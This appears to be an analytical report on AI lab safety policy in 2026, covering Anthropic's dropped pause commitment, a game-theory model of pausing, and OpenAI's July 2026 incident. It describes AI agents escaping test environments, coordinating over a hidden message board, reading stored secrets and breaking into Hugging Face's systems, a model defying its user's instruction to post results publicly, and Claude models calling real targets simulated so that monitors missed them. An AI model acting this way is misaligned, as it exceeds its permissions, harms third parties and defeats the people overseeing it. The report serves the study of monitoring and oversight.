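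Anthropic faced a similar difficulty with its tripwire for AI that automates AI research. Until February 2026 the threshold was the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed a threshold, which reduced the effect of the change.

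OpenAI's declaration about Astra is some evidence that the incentive isn't always decisive. The company itself announced that Astra might have crossed the tripwire, a day after reaching that conclusion and before releasing the model. But the break-in had already made Astra's cyber abilities front-page news, and the declaration delayed the release by weeks rather than years.

A company can weaken the incentive by responding in stages, much as astronomers do with the Torino scale. It would start the less burdensome measures when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a tripwire, and wait for confirmation before starting the more burdensome ones. It could also let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed. The two changes work best together, because an independent judge matters most when the next step is burdensome.

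### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because of the incentive not to declare. Under the old policy, Anthropic said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language, which most readers had taken to mean that Anthropic would pause if it fell behind on safety.

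Anthropic also said that its ambiguous evidence was too weak to persuade governments or rivals to act, and that the US government had become more interested in competing than in regulating. Some of the safeguards it expected to need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND study which found that no company could yet protect a model against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

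Anthropic therefore divided its promises in two. It will keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It turned stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will adopt if others do or if it has a clear lead. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They argue that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a believable warning, because people have more reason to take a danger seriously when a company stops selling its best product than when it publishes a worrying report and carries on. They worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

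They reply that Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and on balance they find this argument stronger than the concerns. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that keeping a promise nobody expected to be binding would have given the company a lasting reason to play down risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz is harsher about the new policy, which he thinks replaces firm barriers with arguments that Anthropic finds reasonable. But he too would rather the company openly retreat from a promise than silently break it.

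The change makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about crossing a threshold, because a crossing now commits the company to less. That weaker commitment is also the change's main drawback. If a company has no promised response, it has an indicator and a threshold but no tripwire, and it is monitoring the scenario in the hope that somebody else will act. Anthropic's new risk reports make up for the weaker commitment only if governments, customers or rivals respond to them. Williams and Freund point out that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

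By August 2026 the two companies had reversed positions. While OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, since a company with adequate safeguards has no reason to stop, but outsiders could compare only the companies' statements about themselves.

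### Pausing as a game

Anthropic's argument about rivals can be modeled as a simple game in which two companies have reached a dangerous threshold and each must decide whether to pause. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, on an invented scale that combines its profits with its interest in avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
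| Company carries on | 2 | 1 |

Each company prefers to pause if the other pauses, and otherwise to carry on. Both would be better off if both paused, but neither will pause if each expects the other to carry on. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 3q and carrying on is worth 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is better only if q exceeds one half.

A pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. If four rivals must all join for it to work, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41%. The company will therefore carry on, even though it would probably trust any one of them to pause.

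In this game, trust is enough to solve the problem, because each company would want to stop if it could verify that the others had. But suppose carrying on alone is worth 4 instead of 2, because the winner would take most of the market. Carrying on is then better whatever the rival does, so verification alone won't help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the situation in July 2026. Companies in it need a penalty for carrying on, which in practice means an enforced law or contract.

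Nobody knows which game the companies are playing, and it may differ between them. A company that trails the leaders could see their pause as a chance to catch up. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

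OpenAI's pause is a partial exception, but a two-week pause barely sets a company back, and the company can do other safety work in the meantime. The game matters more for a halt of a year or longer. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed for that case. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, find that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but such a rule still ties each company's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor.

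In September 2026, state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to negotiate a joint pacing agreement immediately and have third parties verify it, according to a press release from the California Senate. Such an agreement could raise q without action by Congress. The companies would need to agree on a threshold, use the same tests and let the verifiers decide when a model had crossed the threshold. They would also have to let outsiders see enough of their computing to confirm that training had stopped. A company outside the agreement could still continue training.

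## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: monitoring that was not running

Companies can keep an agreement to pause only if they know what their own models are doing, and in July 2026 OpenAI did not. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was already monitoring its models as they worked on other projects, but had not turned the monitoring on for these tests.

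### A danger OpenAI already knew about

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had studied a similar scenario a few months earlier. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it monitored them. METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but that it would not survive serious efforts to stop it. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

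OpenAI also had its own evidence. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, built to work alone for very long periods, that a limited number of staff used under monitoring. In one task, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The rules of a public contest called for posting them on a public website, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there instead. Earlier models had given up when the environment blocked them.

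OpenAI noticed this and other failures and paused access to the model. It built new tests from them, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, and then restored limited access. By early July, OpenAI therefore knew that a persistent model might break out and that monitoring could catch it. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked OpenAI's models to the break-in at Hugging Face.

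OpenAI's Research Categories also included long-range autonomy, but that committed the company to studying the danger and did not require it to monitor for the danger in any particular test.

### Where OpenAI was looking

OpenAI monitors its models mainly by checking their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Other AI systems read this reasoning along with the model's actions and flag anything that looks like cheating, theft or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before July these monitors covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in.

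OpenAI explained that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, where advanced models could have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the reason was that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's rule of monitoring the riskiest work first was sensible, but the company misjudged the risk of these tests. They presumably looked safe because they ran in an isolated environment. But they were meant to measure how well the models could get past security, so OpenAI was relying on the isolation without knowing whether the models could defeat it. The model mainly responsible was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company kept its strongest protections for products.

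In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse or that block its actions, since they would hide what it can do, but not to stop monitoring the model's reasoning, because reading it doesn't change the score. A hacking test is admittedly harder to monitor than ordinary work because the model is meant to attack something. The monitor has to distinguish the permitted target from everything else and will probably raise more false alarms.

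The tests were a form of scenario monitoring, because OpenAI ran them to learn whether its models were becoming dangerous. Model monitoring, which would have shown what the models were doing during the tests, was missing. In the opening section's formula, m is the cost of gathering evidence, in money. Here gathering the evidence caused the harm, so m should also have included the expected damage from the test. If a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10bn of damage, its expected cost is $10m more than its budget.

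### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble long before the break-in. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
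| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal software service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Staff repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
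| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests later that day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the warning in late May and two weeks after the June alert. Either signal left plenty of time to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

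Part of the problem was that different people knew different things. The team that saw the agents communicating in May did not run the response in July. The responders on 27 June also worked out that agents were leaving messages for each other, but when the outage occurred a week later, the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI also handled the outage as an ordinary security matter. When a security team finds an intruder, it closes the gap, changes the passwords and restarts the service, and OpenAI's team did all of this competently. But that procedure doesn't involve finding out why a model behaved as it did or whether it will try again. Researchers who study model behaviour would have asked, but the procedure apparently didn't include them. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI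 now acknowledges that the behaviour of agents does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents.

Knowing that these were hacking tests may also have reassured people. Such tests are bound to produce suspicious activity, so the responders had an innocent explanation once they traced the June alert to one. This is a guess about their thinking, but it fits their advice to let the test continue.

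Finally, OpenAI had no tripwire, meaning that nobody had decided beforehand which signs should stop a test or made it clear who could stop one. On-call staff therefore had to justify interrupting an important project, when the rule could have been that they had to justify letting it continue. As with the biology and cyber thresholds, the choice of default matters a great deal when the evidence is unclear.

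On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They started reading the secrets at about 14:43, so a rule that gave staff half an hour to clear the alert or stop the tests would probably have prevented this.

### Testing a monitor on a known disaster

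OpenAI reviewed the incident and concluded that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. It also built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT.

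Both results are encouraging, but the first probably makes the monitoring look better than it is. OpenAI says that, for its review, it used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It doesn't say how much of this tuning had gone into the system that produced the one-day figure. A monitor that engineers have adjusted after studying an incident should do well on that incident, but the next one may look different.

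Catching a known break-in also doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that flagged every action by every model would have caught this break-in too, but it would have been unusable. OpenAI's claim would be more informative if it included how often the same system sends alerts about harmless work.

Outsiders haven't checked the claim either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded evaluating how well its safeguards worked, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

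Anthropic ran the closest thing to an independent test when it tried its new monitors on break-ins by its Claude models. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, because Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic has published the full record of that case, so OpenAI could run its system on it and report the result. That would be a much fairer test, because OpenAI did not design its system around that incident.

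Even if the 100-fold reduction had applied in full, it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. The reduction would have left about seven, which might have been enough because the agents shared what they learnt. The instructions that keep a model within bounds could also lower its score on a hacking test, so OpenAI can't use them in every test without losing some of the information it wants.

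More important, OpenAI had already received much earlier warnings than its new monitor would have given. Nobody stopped the tests after the alert two weeks ahead, and an alert one day ahead would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. In the earlier formula, h, the chance of catching a real danger in time, is the chance that the monitor raises an alarm multiplied by the chance that staff then stop the work. If the first is 80% and the second is 20%, h is 16%. Raising the first to 100% increases h to 20%, while raising the second to 90% increases it to 72%.

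### What the new monitoring costs

OpenAI has now tried to raise both. Its monitors must cover every trial-and-error training run and every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, they cover all tool use. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI systems, which examine the full sequence of events.

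OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have to give up about a sixth of that work to make room for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't said how much of its computing it now monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

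The opening section's arithmetic can still show when such a bill is worth paying. Only the first input below comes from OpenAI.

| Input, over one year | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring overhead | 20% of the computing monitored | OpenAI's estimate |
| Computing monitored, hacking tests only | $10m | Assumed |
| Computing monitored, all research with tools | $1bn | Assumed |
| Cost of monitoring (m) | $2m or $200m | Follows from the above |
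| Cost of halting the work and rebuilding its environment (c) | $500m | Assumed |
| Share of the loss this prevents (r) | 90% | Assumed |
| Chance that a monitor flags a real break-out in time | 80% | Assumed |
| Chance that staff then stop the work | 90% | Assumed |
| Chance of catching a real danger in time (h) | 72% | Follows from the two above |
| Chance of a false alarm that leads to a full halt (f) | 2% | Assumed |

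The next table gives the yearly probability of a serious break-out above which monitoring is better than dismissing the danger.

| Loss from a break-out | Hacking tests only, $2m | All research with tools, $200m |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 1 in 25 | Monitoring is never the best choice |
| $10bn | 1 in 510 | 1 in 29 |
| $100bn | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 310 |
| $1,000bn | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 3,100 |

Monitoring the hacking tests would have been cheap, because the 20% overhead would have applied only to them and not to OpenAI's whole research programme. Even if a break-out could do no more than $10bn of damage, OpenAI could have justified leaving the monitors off only if it put the chance of a break-out below 1 in 510 a year. An estimate that low would have been hard to defend, because by early July OpenAI had already seen a persistent model escape from one restricted environment.

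Whether to monitor everything is a much closer decision. At $200m a year, it isn't worth paying for just to prevent another incident the size of July's, assuming such an incident costs less than $1bn. OpenAI has published no estimate of the damage. It says the incident affected no customer data, though Alabama's attorney general has since sent the company a subpoena. The case for spending $200m a year depends on the chance of an incident at least ten times worse, which nobody has yet seen. It is reasonable to fear one as models improve, but July's events only partly support that fear. Wider monitoring also guards against more kinds of break-out, so the probability to compare with the table is higher too.

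The $200m is also wasted if staff ignore the alerts. If the chance that they stop the work is 20% instead of 90%, h falls to 16%, and monitoring all research is no longer the best choice, whatever the probability and whichever of the four losses applies. The company would do better either to accept the risk or to halt the work and rebuild the environment straight away. Most of the monitor's value therefore depends on the duty to pause, which costs very little compared with the $200m.

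It may also make false alarms cheaper. In the calculation, each one leads to a full halt costing $500m, so a 2% chance of one adds $10m a year, five times the cost of monitoring the hacking tests. If staff can usually clear an alarm after a short pause, the true figure is far lower. But if they have to clear several every night, they may start to dismiss them without checking properly, which would lower the second of the two chances again.

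The cost of monitoring will grow with every new training run and test, while the monitoring may become less effective. In September, Fortune (2026) reported Pachocki's warning that reading a model's chain of thought was becoming a less reliable way to check its behaviour. OpenAI could then spend the same 20% on monitoring that is less likely to produce a useful warning, and it would have to revise the calculation with each new model.

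### Other companies' incidents

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Nine days after the disclosure, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases of Claude models entering the systems of real organisations. Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. In August it found a fourth case, which had gone undetected since January.

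All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to raise an alarm.

Unlike in OpenAI's case, each run involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide anything. It also has not reported that staff saw early warnings and set them aside. But neither company had a monitor that stopped its models before they reached somebody else's systems, and both at first treated the problem as a technical fault. Anthropic initially called its incidents closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had written that it thought the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, the company decided that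 the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

Other organisations have had incidents too. Axios reports that Meta's models also broke into real systems during tests before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a faulty barrier was not the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Many of these were presumably much less serious than a break-in.

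Several organisations made the same misjudgement when they ran hacking tests on capable models and relied on the test environment, or on the model's good behaviour, to prevent harm. As far as anyone has reported, only OpenAI also ignored warnings for six weeks.

A company that has reported no incidents may not have looked hard enough. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but missed the set containing the fourth incident. Its second search covered about 481 million. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing old records can't prevent the harm they describe, but it can show a company which tests it should have been monitoring.

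METR wants companies to track such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Its inquiry with Redwood Research covered how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI chose what to monitor. Almost everything public about that choice still comes from OpenAI.
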